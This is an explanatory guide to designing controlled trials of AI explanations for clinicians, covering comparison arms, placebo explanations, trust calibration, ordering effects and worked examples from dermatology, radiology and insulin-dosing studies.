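# How to design controlled trials of AI explanations for clinicians: diagnostic accuracy and trust calibration

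## What does a trial of AI explanations test?

Diagnostic AI systems take in an image or a patient's record and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a measurement. Many also show the clinician an explanation. For example, a dermatologist examines a magnified photograph of a mole to decide whether to remove it. The AI displays a diagnosis of melanoma, a heat map that is brightest over one edge of the mole, and a line of text listing the suspicious features detected there. A controlled trial of AI explanations measures whether clinicians diagnose better with the heat map and text than with the AI's answer alone, and whether they rely on the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

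*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues in which 116 clinicians judged the same 15 images three times: alone, then with the AI's diagnosis and its overall accuracy figures, then with text and heat maps added. The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% once they saw the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation produced no statistically significant further gain (P = 0.34), yet the paper is titled *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Whether more trust without more accuracy is a good result depends on whether the extra trust went to the AI's correct answers or to its mistakes, which were common, since its balanced accuracy on its test images was 80%.

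### Kinds of explanation

The AI answer is the diagnosis or estimate the system gives for a case, without any reasons. The explanation is anything else on the screen meant to show why the system gave that answer or how the system works.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, call the heat map the prototypical explanation in clinical AI. A heat map colours each region of an image by how strongly it affects the model's output. It shows the clinician which regions mattered, but not what in those regions affected the output. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 37 of them used heat maps or other methods that score parts of the input by importance.

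Eleven of the 51 used examples instead. The system may show similar past cases, or prototypes, which are fragments of training images that resemble fragments of the new one. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses prototypes to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image. They taught clinicians to read its explanations with the phrase "this looks like that".

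When the input is a patient's record rather than an image, the explanation is often a list of feature contributions, which shows the measurements that raised or lowered the score and the weight of each. In *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, the display for a patient with a sepsis risk score of 76.2% shows a high breathing rate, a high pulse and low albumin (a blood protein) as the main reasons for the score.

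*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested two formats of written explanation from GPT-4: step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis, and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

None of these displays is guaranteed to show how the system reached its answer. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which many heat-map methods produced pictures that did not depend on the underlying model, and Spitzer and colleagues give a similar warning about the reasons language models state. A trial with clinicians measures how a display affects the people who read it, not whether the display is faithful to the system.

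Trial designers need to decide before the trial starts whether the probability that a prediction is correct counts as an explanation. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, counts it as one, although it indicates how sure a clinician should be of the prediction without giving a reason for it. If only the clinicians who get a heat map also get the probability, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Chanda and colleagues avoided a version of this problem by showing the AI's accuracy figures both with and without the explanation.

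### Trust, reliance and confidence

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) draws on research about autopilots, ships and factories, and most later work on clinical AI borrows its vocabulary from that paper or the same tradition. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

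In a diagnostic trial, reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far the AI's answer changes the clinician's decision. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the clinician's confidence in their own skill. A radiologist may trust the AI but be too rushed to consult it. Clinicians also sometimes rely on AI they doubt. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but followed it anyway. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what clinicians did.

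A clinician's confidence in their own diagnosis is a third quantity, which investigators have sometimes mistaken for trust. Rosenbacke's review includes a study of 13 radiologists that used their confidence ratings to measure trust in the AI. But a radiologist can be very confident in her diagnosis because she has decided to ignore the AI.

Nicolson and colleagues measured confidence, trust and reliance separately. Their ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, rated their confidence at 3.33 out of 5 with the AI answer and 3.39 once they also had the explanation, a small but statistically significant rise. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, which could easily be chance, and reliance barely changed. The researchers suspect that some participants grew more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. If the researchers had measured only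 confidence, they might have reported that explanations build trust.

Confidence calibration is how closely a clinician's confidence in their diagnoses matches how often those diagnoses are correct. It concerns clinicians' knowledge of their own ability, so a trial can find that it improved even though clinicians became no better at judging the AI.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Clinicians can over-rely on an AI, which means following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, which means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See open with an example of each from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. An explanation that makes clinicians trust everything the AI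 produces will eliminate under-reliance but worsen over-reliance.

The better target is trust calibration, the degree to which trust or reliance rises and falls with the AI's reliability. An average doesn't measure this. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a clinician believes every answer with 80% certainty, her average trust matches the AI's accuracy but doesn't help her pick out the wrong answers. Lee and See call this poor resolution, where large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in trust.

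Estimates of a measurement such as foetal age are harder to classify as right or wrong, because none is exactly correct. Nicolson and colleagues instead check whether the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. They count over-reliance when the clinician moved towards an AI estimate that was no closer, and under-reliance when the clinician did not move towards one that was closer.

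Research on AI explanations has mostly measured clinicians' trust, which is less useful than testing whether explanations protect them from accepting wrong answers. Average trust can rise while calibration improves, worsens or stays the same. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured trust or confidence with a dedicated instrument, and 24 of those found that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested for protection against wrong answers. Two of the six found a benefit, both with displays designed for that purpose.

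### Two effects, two subtractions

A trial compares arms, the conditions under which clinicians work. In the unaided arm they diagnose without AI. In the answer-only arm they see the AI answer. In the explanation arm they see the same AI answer plus an explanation. Two differences follow:

- effect of the explanation = explanation arm − answer-only arm
- effect of the whole AI system = explanation arm − unaided arm

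Both apply to accuracy. Only the first applies to trust calibration, since clinicians in the unaided arm have no AI to trust.

Crediting an explanation with the gain from the whole AI system overstates the explanation's benefit. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI answer and 88.5% with a heat map added. The whole system raised scores by 6.0 percentage points, but the explanation added only 0.8 of that, which was not statistically significant. Yet the review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of explanations improving decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* makes the right comparison, between the AI answer alone and the AI answer with an explanation. Its 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the answer alone and 82.7% with the explanation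 added, a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

The words "same AI answer" in the definition also matter, because a trial that changes the answer along with the explanation can't separate their effects. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four arms. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points above the unaided arm and 7.2 points above the answer-only arm. Some of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better answers, since GPT-4 got 80% of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step and 75% when not. The advantage over the answer-only arm remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was correct. It was no longer significant when the investigators kept only the cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong, although they point out that this discards cases where AI support made a larger difference.

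Even a well-controlled comparison of accuracy doesn't show whether clinicians' trust in the AI is well calibrated. Suppose clinicians classify 100 moles as melanoma or harmless, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, a clinician who rejects a wrong AI answer always gives the right one. The numbers below are invented.

| Arm | Agrees with the AI when it is right (of 80) | Agrees with the AI when it is wrong (of 20) | Correct diagnoses (of 100) | Gap between the two agreement rates |
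|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) | 70 | 25 points |
| Explanation A | 72 (90%) | 13 (65%) | 79 | 25 points |
| Explanation B | 56 (70%) | 6 (30%) | 70 | 40 points |

Explanation A raises accuracy by nine points and does nothing for calibration. Clinicians agree with the AI more often across the board, by 15 points whether it is right or wrong, and they come out ahead because it is usually right. Explanation B leaves accuracy where it was. Clinicians catch four more of the AI's errors and throw away four more of its correct answers, but their agreement now tracks the AI's correctness much more closely. (Agreement is a crude measure of reliance, because a clinician might have reached the same diagnosis alone.)

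The gain from Explanation A also depends on how often the AI is right. If an explanation raises agreement with the AI by the same amount *d* whether the AI is right or wrong, and the AI is right on a share *p* of cases, accuracy changes by *d* × (2*p* − 1). With *d* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.8, that is the nine-point gain in the table. On a harder set of cases where the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy by three points. If a trial reports only accuracy, its results could favor Explanation A even though the explanation could do harm at a hospital with unusual patients.

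A study of language models may already have found something like the first pattern. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both results in their title, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

### Why explanations might help, and why they might harm

Explanations are meant to let clinicians check a model's reasoning. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia and has learned that asthma lowers it. Asthmatic patients in the training data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who sees only the low risk score might send an asthmatic patient home, but would have a good chance of noticing the problem if asthma were listed as a reason for the score.

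This requires the flaw to be visible in the explanation and the clinician to look for it. Blackman and Veerapen note that an explanation can seem rational while the answer is wrong, and fluent text may make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists in the answer-only arm accepted wrong diagnoses between 25% and 31% of the time, compared with between 63% and 80% for those who saw the ranked list of five. The comparison is rough because the AI's mistakes were not on identical cases in each arm, but the gap is large. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* suggests that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust that an unreliable system loses. That is bad for trust calibration, even if it may appeal to a developer, because the clinicians had good reason to lose that trust.

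Explanations also take effort to read. None of the participants in the foetal-age study had used heat maps to analyse images before, and one found it confusing that the highlighted boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Nicolson and colleagues suggest that deciphering the display may take effort away from the diagnosis, though they did not measure this. Rosenbacke describes interviews in which physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations they found long or redundant, or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

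Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. As The Hospitalist reports, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, for written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models. These predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), and the explanations did not restore it.

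## What should the explanation be compared with?

The question a trial can answer depends on what investigators compare the explanation with: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer plus a confidence score, or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no useful information about the case.

| Comparison | What differs | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only − unaided | The AI answer | Effect of the answer |
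| Explanation − unaided | The answer and the explanation | Effect of the whole system |
| Explanation − answer only | Everything shown beyond the answer | Effect of the explanation, including any effect of simply having more on the screen |
| Answer with confidence score − answer only | The score | Effect of knowing how sure the AI is |
| Explanation − placebo explanation | The content of the explanation | Effect of the reasons themselves |
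| Placebo explanation − answer only | The presence of something that looks like an explanation | Effect of appearance |

### The cost of leaving out the answer-only arm

A basic complete design has three arms: no AI prediction, a prediction alone, and a prediction with an explanation. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* randomly assigned members of the public to these arms and had them read excerpts from radiology reports and judge whether the body part described was abnormal.

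Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, did not test their model's predictions without explanations. The model forecasts how patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. This is not diagnosis, but the design problem is the same. Twenty oncologists each assessed ten patients and predicted whether the cancer would at least stop growing, first from the patient's data, then again with the model's prediction and charts showing how much each feature contributed to it. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65 (P = 0.0431), or about 16 more correct predictions out of 200.

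Prelaj and colleagues present this as a benefit of explainable AI, but no oncologist saw the prediction without the charts. If the prediction alone would have brought them to 0.65, the charts added nothing. If it would have brought them to 0.60, the charts added five points, and if it would have brought them to 0.68, the charts lowered the result by three points. The results fit all three possibilities, and some of the gain may also have come from looking at each patient twice.

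The study's other results have the same ambiguity. Agreement between lung cancer specialists and other oncologists rose from 0.11 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two doctors who see the same prediction will tend to agree more, whether or not it comes with an explanation. The team plans a randomised trial of the tool, and including a group that sees the prediction without the charts would show whether the charts themselves make a difference.

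Comparing several explanations with each other doesn't make up for a missing answer-only arm. Ud Din and colleagues single out one study for its rigour. It randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of explanation. Participants understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations most. These show how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. A trial like this can rank explanations, but the top-ranked one might still be no better than the AI's answer alone.

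Even when investigators include an answer-only condition, they can misread it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first unaided, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with that dose and an explanation. Their average error, measured against an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The investigators conclude that the dose alone "contributed little" to accuracy and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. But the recommended dose reduced the error by 0.13 units, about as much as the 0.12 units from adding the explanation. Neither reduction was statistically significant on its own, though the combined reduction was.

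The unaided arm has a smaller role, but investigators need it to claim that the AI system as a whole helps. They also need to decide which resources unaided clinicians may use. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists in the control group looked things up on the internet, as they would at work, although none reported using a language model. Allowing such searches is sensible if the same rule applies to every arm.

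### Adding a confidence score

If the display will show both the AI's confidence score and its reasons, an arm with the answer and score but no reasons lets investigators separate the effect of the reasons from that of the score. With enough clinicians, they can test all four combinations: the answer alone, with the score, with the reasons, and with both. They can also see whether reasons still help clinicians who already know the AI's confidence.

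*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) compared explanations with a baseline condition and with confidence scores in an experiment outside medicine. People who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of its confidence, as people in the baseline condition did. If the explanations had helped them judge the AI, they would have switched more often when it was more confident. The explanations also did not raise accuracy, which trended slightly downward.

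### Placebo and faulty explanations

A clinician who sees a heat map might do better for reasons unrelated to which areas it highlights. The picture may make the AI look more competent, or lead the clinician to spend longer on the case. Comparing the real explanation with a placebo tests for these effects. Clinicians can't be blinded to whether they receive an explanation, but a placebo arm allows them to be blinded to whether it is real.

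*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an early test in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. Some saw the AI's prediction with the words that influenced it highlighted, and others saw it with the same number of words highlighted at random. Random highlighting significantly increased trust in the AI, though less than real highlighting did.

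Random highlighting could also improve accuracy. The AI in that experiment was right about 87% of the time, so if participants agreed with it ten percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy would rise by 7.4 points. Without a placebo arm, researchers might credit that gain to the choice of highlighted words.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models as stand-ins for readers. The models judged an energy forecast with or without a written explanation, and their stated confidence was higher with one. A placebo control showed that the increase came from the presence of text, regardless of its content. This is a reason to include a placebo arm in a clinical trial, but because the readers were language models, it is weak evidence of how clinicians would react.

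A trial that compares useful explanations with placebo explanations may not detect a difference between them if it measures only satisfaction. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people working on puzzles with an AI agent were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones, but they scored higher with the useful ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports the same pattern.

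Investigators can use an uninformative or a faulty explanation as the control, depending on what they want to test. An uninformative explanation might restate the diagnosis and the facts of the case in the form of an argument. If clinicians do as well with it as with the real explanation, the real reasons are adding nothing. A faulty explanation gives bad reasons for the same AI answer. If clinicians do equally well with good and bad reasons, they are probably ignoring the reasons.

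He and colleagues used faulty explanations in ten cases. Their normal explanation listed items, such as blood glucose readings and earlier insulin doses, with the amount by which each raised or lowered the recommended dose. To make the faulty version, they randomly shuffled the amounts among the items, so that a high glucose reading might appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled items described a rare but plausible clinical situation. As usual, the clinicians chose a dose alone and then with the AI's recommendation before they saw the explanation, and they weren't told it was faulty.

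When the reasons were nonsense, the benefit of the explanation shrank and sometimes reversed, and junior doctors were especially vulnerable. This is evidence that the clinicians took in the content, since otherwise they would have responded to both versions alike. But the benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who noticed the nonsense, kept the right dose and felt less sure of it could therefore lower the score, so trials should report accuracy and confidence separately.

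Higher accuracy with real explanations than with faulty ones doesn't show that the real ones help. Suppose clinicians score 75% with the AI's answer alone, 75% when a real explanation is added, and 65% when a faulty one is added. The ten-point gap arises entirely because the faulty explanation lowered accuracy. A trial with faulty explanations therefore needs an answer-only arm.

A good placebo matches the real explanation in everything except the content under test. For a heat map, investigators can keep the size and brightness of the coloured patch but move it elsewhere on the image. For a written rationale, they can match the length, tone and layout. The placebo should be believable enough that clinicians don't dismiss it at a glance, as they might if a heat map for a lung scan highlighted the empty space outside the body. Because placebos deceive participants, investigators should use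 them in studies with test cases, where no patient can be harmed, and tell participants about the deception afterwards.

### A worked example with radiologists

The trial by Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians and had both an unaided arm and a nearly answer-only arm, but it is still hard to tell how much of its main result is due to explanations.

The 101 radiologists, all from the United States, each typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two scans. Three of the four groups also received text from GPT-4. The investigators prompted it for only a diagnosis in one group (the standard prompt), for the ranked list in another, and for the step-by-step reasoning in the third.

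| Arm | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Average length of its text | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the unaided arm (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 24 | – | – | – |
| Standard output | 24 | 15 (75%) | 63 words | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 13 (65%) by first choice, 16 (80%) by any of the five | 209 words | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
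| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 (80%) | 189 words | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the standard output has a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points (P = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues think the advantage arose because the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the AI's errors. But the radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step text as with the standard output, and the two texts also differed in ways other than the reasoning.

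The three texts differ most in their answers. The paper prints all three for a woman with a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The step-by-step text gives the diagnosis as metastatic ocular melanoma. The standard output gives metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", and the ranked list puts metastatic carcinoma first and doesn't include melanoma. A radiologist who did better on this case with the step-by-step text may simply have copied a better answer.

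By a rough calculation, better AI answers could account for a good part of the 7.2 points, though probably not all of it. GPT-4 got one more case right with the step-by-step prompt than with the standard one, which is 5% of the cases. Suppose radiologists adopt a correct AI diagnosis 90% of the time, which is close to what happened in the trial. The extra correct answer would then raise their accuracy by 4.5 points if they never solved such cases when the AI was wrong, or by 2.5 points if they solved 40% of them.

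The step-by-step text was also three times as long as the standard output. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the ranked lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step text, and the radiologists who read them scored 9.7 points lower than the step-by-step group. But the lists also differed in other ways. GPT-4's first choice was right less often in them, and seeing five possible diagnoses may have made radiologists less likely to consider others.

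Another flaw is that the standard output, which was supposed to be a diagnosis without an explanation, sometimes included brief reasons. For the woman with melanoma, it was three sentences long and linked the scan findings to the diagnosis. If those reasons helped, the comparison underestimates the benefit of reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for these differences statistically. In the regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard output (P = 0.016). In a separate analysis that adjusted for the length of the AI's text, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the advantage over the standard output fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. They reported no confidence interval for the smaller figure.

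Neither adjustment can replace giving both groups the same answers. The first assumes that the regression correctly describes how a right or wrong answer affects radiologists on both easy and hard cases. The second relies on very little overlap in length, because almost every step-by-step text was longer than almost every standard one. It also adjusts for time, which the explanation partly determines. If reasoning helps by making radiologists think longer, this adjustment removes some of the benefit the trial was meant to measure.

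The investigators also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy in these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the standard output was now 4.4 points and not statistically significant. The ranked list, which had done worst of the AI formats, now had the highest accuracy.

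Spitzer and colleagues reasonably object that discarding cases reduces the analysis's statistical power. The percentages would fit a subset of only eight cases (149 correct diagnoses out of 192 in the unaided arm, for example), although sixteen would also fit. A non-significant result from so few cases doesn't show that reasoning is useless. But the discarded cases include those where GPT-4 was right with one prompt and wrong with another, and better answers would produce a large difference there. The trial's best evidence for step-by-step reasoning may therefore come from the cases where its effect is hardest to separate from that of better answers.

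The investigators say they deliberately kept the differences in accuracy to mimic how doctors use language models. This is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between the two prompts, because the hospital would also get the better prompt's more accurate answers. The trial provides reasonable evidence that the step-by-step prompt helps radiologists more than the standard one, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from reading the reasoning.

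### Freeze the AI answer

The problem can be written as a sum. Let *Y*(*A*, *R*) be the clinicians' accuracy when they see answers *A* with reasons *R*. The standard output gave answers *A*₁ with brief reasons *R*₁, and the step-by-step text gave answers *A*₂ with full reasons *R*₂. The difference between the two groups is

*Y*(*A*₂, *R*₂) − *Y*(*A*₁, *R*₁) = [*Y*(*A*₂, *R*₂) − *Y*(*A*₂, none)] + [*Y*(*A*₂, none) − *Y*(*A*₁, *R*₁)]

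The first bracket is the effect of the explanation. The second compares one set of answers without reasons to a different set with brief reasons, so it doesn't measure whether step-by-step reasoning helps. The two brackets can't be estimated separately from the trial's data because no radiologist saw *A*₂ without reasons. If the comparison group sees *A*₂ without reasons, the second bracket is zero.

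Designers should keep the AI's answer to each case the same across arms and vary only the explanation. To do this, they run the AI once on every case before the trial, store the answer, and show it in identical words in every arm that includes AI.

This is easy for heat maps, because the software computes the map after the AI has produced its answer. It is harder for language models, because asking for reasons can change the answer. The simplest solution is to generate the reasoned version first and cut everything but the final diagnosis for the answer-only arm. In the melanoma case, one group would read the full argument and the other would read only "metastatic ocular melanoma". Investigators could instead give the model a fixed diagnosis and ask it to write a justification. This would let them test several formats with the same answer, but the model might argue differently for a diagnosis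 it would not have chosen, so the text may not resemble what clinicians would see in practice.

Using the same model in every arm is not enough, as GPT-4's three accuracy figures show. In *DiagLink* (2026), 12 physicians used different diagnostic assistants built on the same language model and medical database, so a better model could not account for differences between the assistants. But physicians who chat with an assistant ask different questions and get different answers, and a trial of explanations needs tighter control over the answers they see.

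Some researchers write the AI's output themselves, which gives them full control over which answers are wrong. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, the team invented all the treatment recommendations to keep the format standard, and told the physicians afterwards that no real AI had produced them. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses and underdoses, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop an unsafe recommendation.

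### What else to match or measure

Even when the AI's answer is the same in every arm, the arms can differ in other ways. If a difference would also occur when a hospital switched on the explanation, it is part of the treatment, and designers should measure it rather than remove it. They should remove any difference that comes only from the trial's design, because it is a confound.

When an explanation is compared with the bare answer, its length and reading time are usually part of the treatment, because any explanation takes longer to read than none. Investigators should report the time spent on each case beside accuracy, since a hospital would want to know if a two-point gain adds a minute per patient. They should not adjust for time in the main analysis. Length becomes a confound when the claim is about the type of explanation. If one format has 200 words and the other has 60, the trial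 can't show that the first has the better structure, so both should have the same word limit.

An explanation may contain new clinical information, which is easy to overlook. If a list of feature contributions mentions a low albumin level that appears nowhere else on the screen, clinicians may do better because they have learned a test result. Giving every arm all the facts that the explanation mentions prevents this. Prelaj and colleagues did this by giving the oncologists all nine of the model's input measurements before they saw its output. Lukassen and colleagues' written explanations described the forecasting model's error rates and feature contributions, so both sides of their main comparison received those numbers and only one also received the text. The text did not improve accuracy, which was 39% with it and 42% without it.

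An explanation can draw attention to a finding without supplying a new one. For example, a radiologist may overlook a small shadow on a scan until a heat map marks it. The shadow was on the image in every arm, so the benefit of noticing it is an effect of the explanation.

An explanation can convey the AI's confidence without giving a percentage. One of the four explanations in the intensive-care simulation described how much better the recommended treatment was than the alternatives, so a doctor could see how close the decision was. Another gave the predicted change in the risk of death. If the trial is meant to test the effect of the reasons, the other arms should show the same figures. If the hospital plans to introduce the whole display, the figures can appear only in the explanation arm, but the investigators should then attribute any benefit to the whole display rather than to the reasons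 alone.

Apart from the explanation, the screens should look alike. *DiagLink* describes a study in which the researchers matched the visual design of a comparison system so that physicians would not favour the more attractive one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* found that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, placebo explanations were no more satisfying than no explanation, and it suggests making the groups' experiences more similar. An answer-only screen can have the same layout and number of clicks as the explanation screen without including a placebo explanation.

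Some systems show an explanation only if the clinician clicks for it. In the hospital version of the insulin system, for example, He and colleagues put the explanation behind a button. A trial that shows everyone the explanation measures the effect of reading it, which may be larger than the effect of having it available. To estimate the effect in the hospital, investigators should keep the button, record who presses it, and include everyone in the comparison, whether or not they press it.

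Trial designers also need to decide what training each arm gets. The oncologists in the lung cancer study received video tutorials on how to read the charts. Only clinicians who will see an explanation need lessons on reading it, and those lessons are part of the treatment if the hospital would also provide them in routine use. Clinicians in every arm that includes the AI's answers should get general lessons about the AI, such as how often it is wrong and on which patients.

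With a fixed number of participants, each extra arm makes the groups smaller. Splitting 101 radiologists into four groups left 23 to 30 in each, which is one reason the confidence interval around the 7.2-point gain was so wide. A small trial of explanations should prioritize the answer-only and explanation arms. If its claim is about the content of the reasons, it should add a placebo arm before an unaided one. Investigators can also have each clinician work in several arms, which requires fewer people but means the order of the conditions can affect the results.

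## In what order should clinicians see the case, the AI's answer and the explanation?

A clinician who reads one batch of scans without explanations and a second batch with them may do better the second time because of practice or worse because of fatigue. She may also remember cases or keep an opinion of the AI from the first round. If the explanations always come last, the trial's estimate of their effect will include all of these influences.

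Four designs deal with this problem in different ways.

| Design | What each clinician does | What the comparison estimates | Precision | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups | Works in one condition throughout | Effect of always having explanations rather than never having them | Low | One group may be more skilled by chance |
| Crossover | Works in one condition, takes a break, then works in the other, in random order | Effect of explanations on the same clinician | High | Clinicians remember cases or keep what they learned in the first condition |
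| Case-by-case assignment | Sees explanations for a random half of the cases | Effect of an explanation on one case, for clinicians who also see them on others | High | Trust or distrust spills over to the next case |
| Staged | Judges each case unaided, then with the AI answer, then with the explanation | Effect of the explanation plus the effect of another look | High | Practice, fatigue and memory are mixed in with the explanation |

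### Parallel groups

In a parallel-group trial, investigators randomly assign each clinician to the same condition for all cases. No clinician sees a case twice or works without explanations after learning from them, so this design best isolates how trust in an AI develops over many cases.

The main weakness is that clinicians differ in skill. If radiologists' accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%, one small group could easily be several points more accurate than the other before the trial starts. Investigators can reduce the imbalance by recruiting more clinicians or balancing the groups on experience. They can also have every clinician diagnose a few cases without the AI at the start and adjust the results for those scores.

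Small parallel groups can detect only large effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with university students in parallel groups of 20. On logic questions from a law school admission test, students who saw an AI's answer with its written explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer, a gap large enough to detect easily with groups of that size. On visual puzzles, the four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Groups of 20 are too small to show whether a seven-point spread is real, and explanations often have smaller effects than that on clinicians.

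### Crossover with a washout period

In a crossover trial, each clinician works in both conditions, in random order. The washout is the break between the two conditions, meant to be long enough for clinicians to forget the cases.

A crossover is more precise because it compares clinicians with themselves. Let *ρ* be the correlation between clinicians' scores in the two conditions, which is high if the people who do well in one also do well in the other. If scores vary about equally in both conditions, then for the same precision

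clinicians needed in a crossover = clinicians needed in parallel groups × (1 − *ρ*) / 2

The formula divides by two because every clinician contributes to both conditions. It includes the factor 1 − *ρ* because subtracting one of a clinician's scores from the other removes the effect of skill common to both. With a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many clinicians as a parallel-group trial.

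The gain in precision can be larger in practice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, each of the 76 dermatologists worked with the AI's answer alone and then with an explanation. The published averages and confidence intervals imply a correlation of roughly 0.66 between their two scores, so the 2.8-point increase with the explanation had a standard error of about 1.1 points. With two separate groups of 38, the standard error would have been about 2.6 points, and the increase would have been indistinguishable from chance. Matching the study's precision with parallel groups would have taken more than 400 dermatologists. Some of the correlation arose because the dermatologists saw the same images both times, so a crossover with new images would gain less precision.

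Clinicians may remember images that are reused. The dermatologists had at least two weeks between rounds, and three weeks on average. The researchers also cite evidence, from radiology rather than dermatology, that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a washout period like this removes only memory of the cases, and clinicians may still have become better at the task or more suspicious of the AI.

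Investigators can use different cases in each session so that clinicians don't rely on memory of earlier cases, but one set may be harder than the other. Counterbalancing solves this by pairing each condition equally often with each case set and each session. With two conditions and two case sets, this requires four equal-sized groups of clinicians.

In this invented example, clinicians score 70% on set A with the answer alone. The explanation adds two points, practice adds three in the second session, and scores are four points lower on set B because it is harder.

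| Group | Session 1 | Score | Session 2 | Score | Explanation − answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, answer only | 70% | Set B, explanation | 71% | +1 |
| 2 | Set B, answer only | 66% | Set A, explanation | 75% | +9 |
| 3 | Set A, explanation | 72% | Set B, answer only | 69% | +3 |
| 4 | Set B, explanation | 68% | Set A, answer only | 73% | −5 |

The four differences average two points, which is the true effect. Practice and difficulty cancel out because they help each condition as often as they hurt it. No single group's difference equals the true effect, and the fourth group's makes a helpful explanation look harmful.

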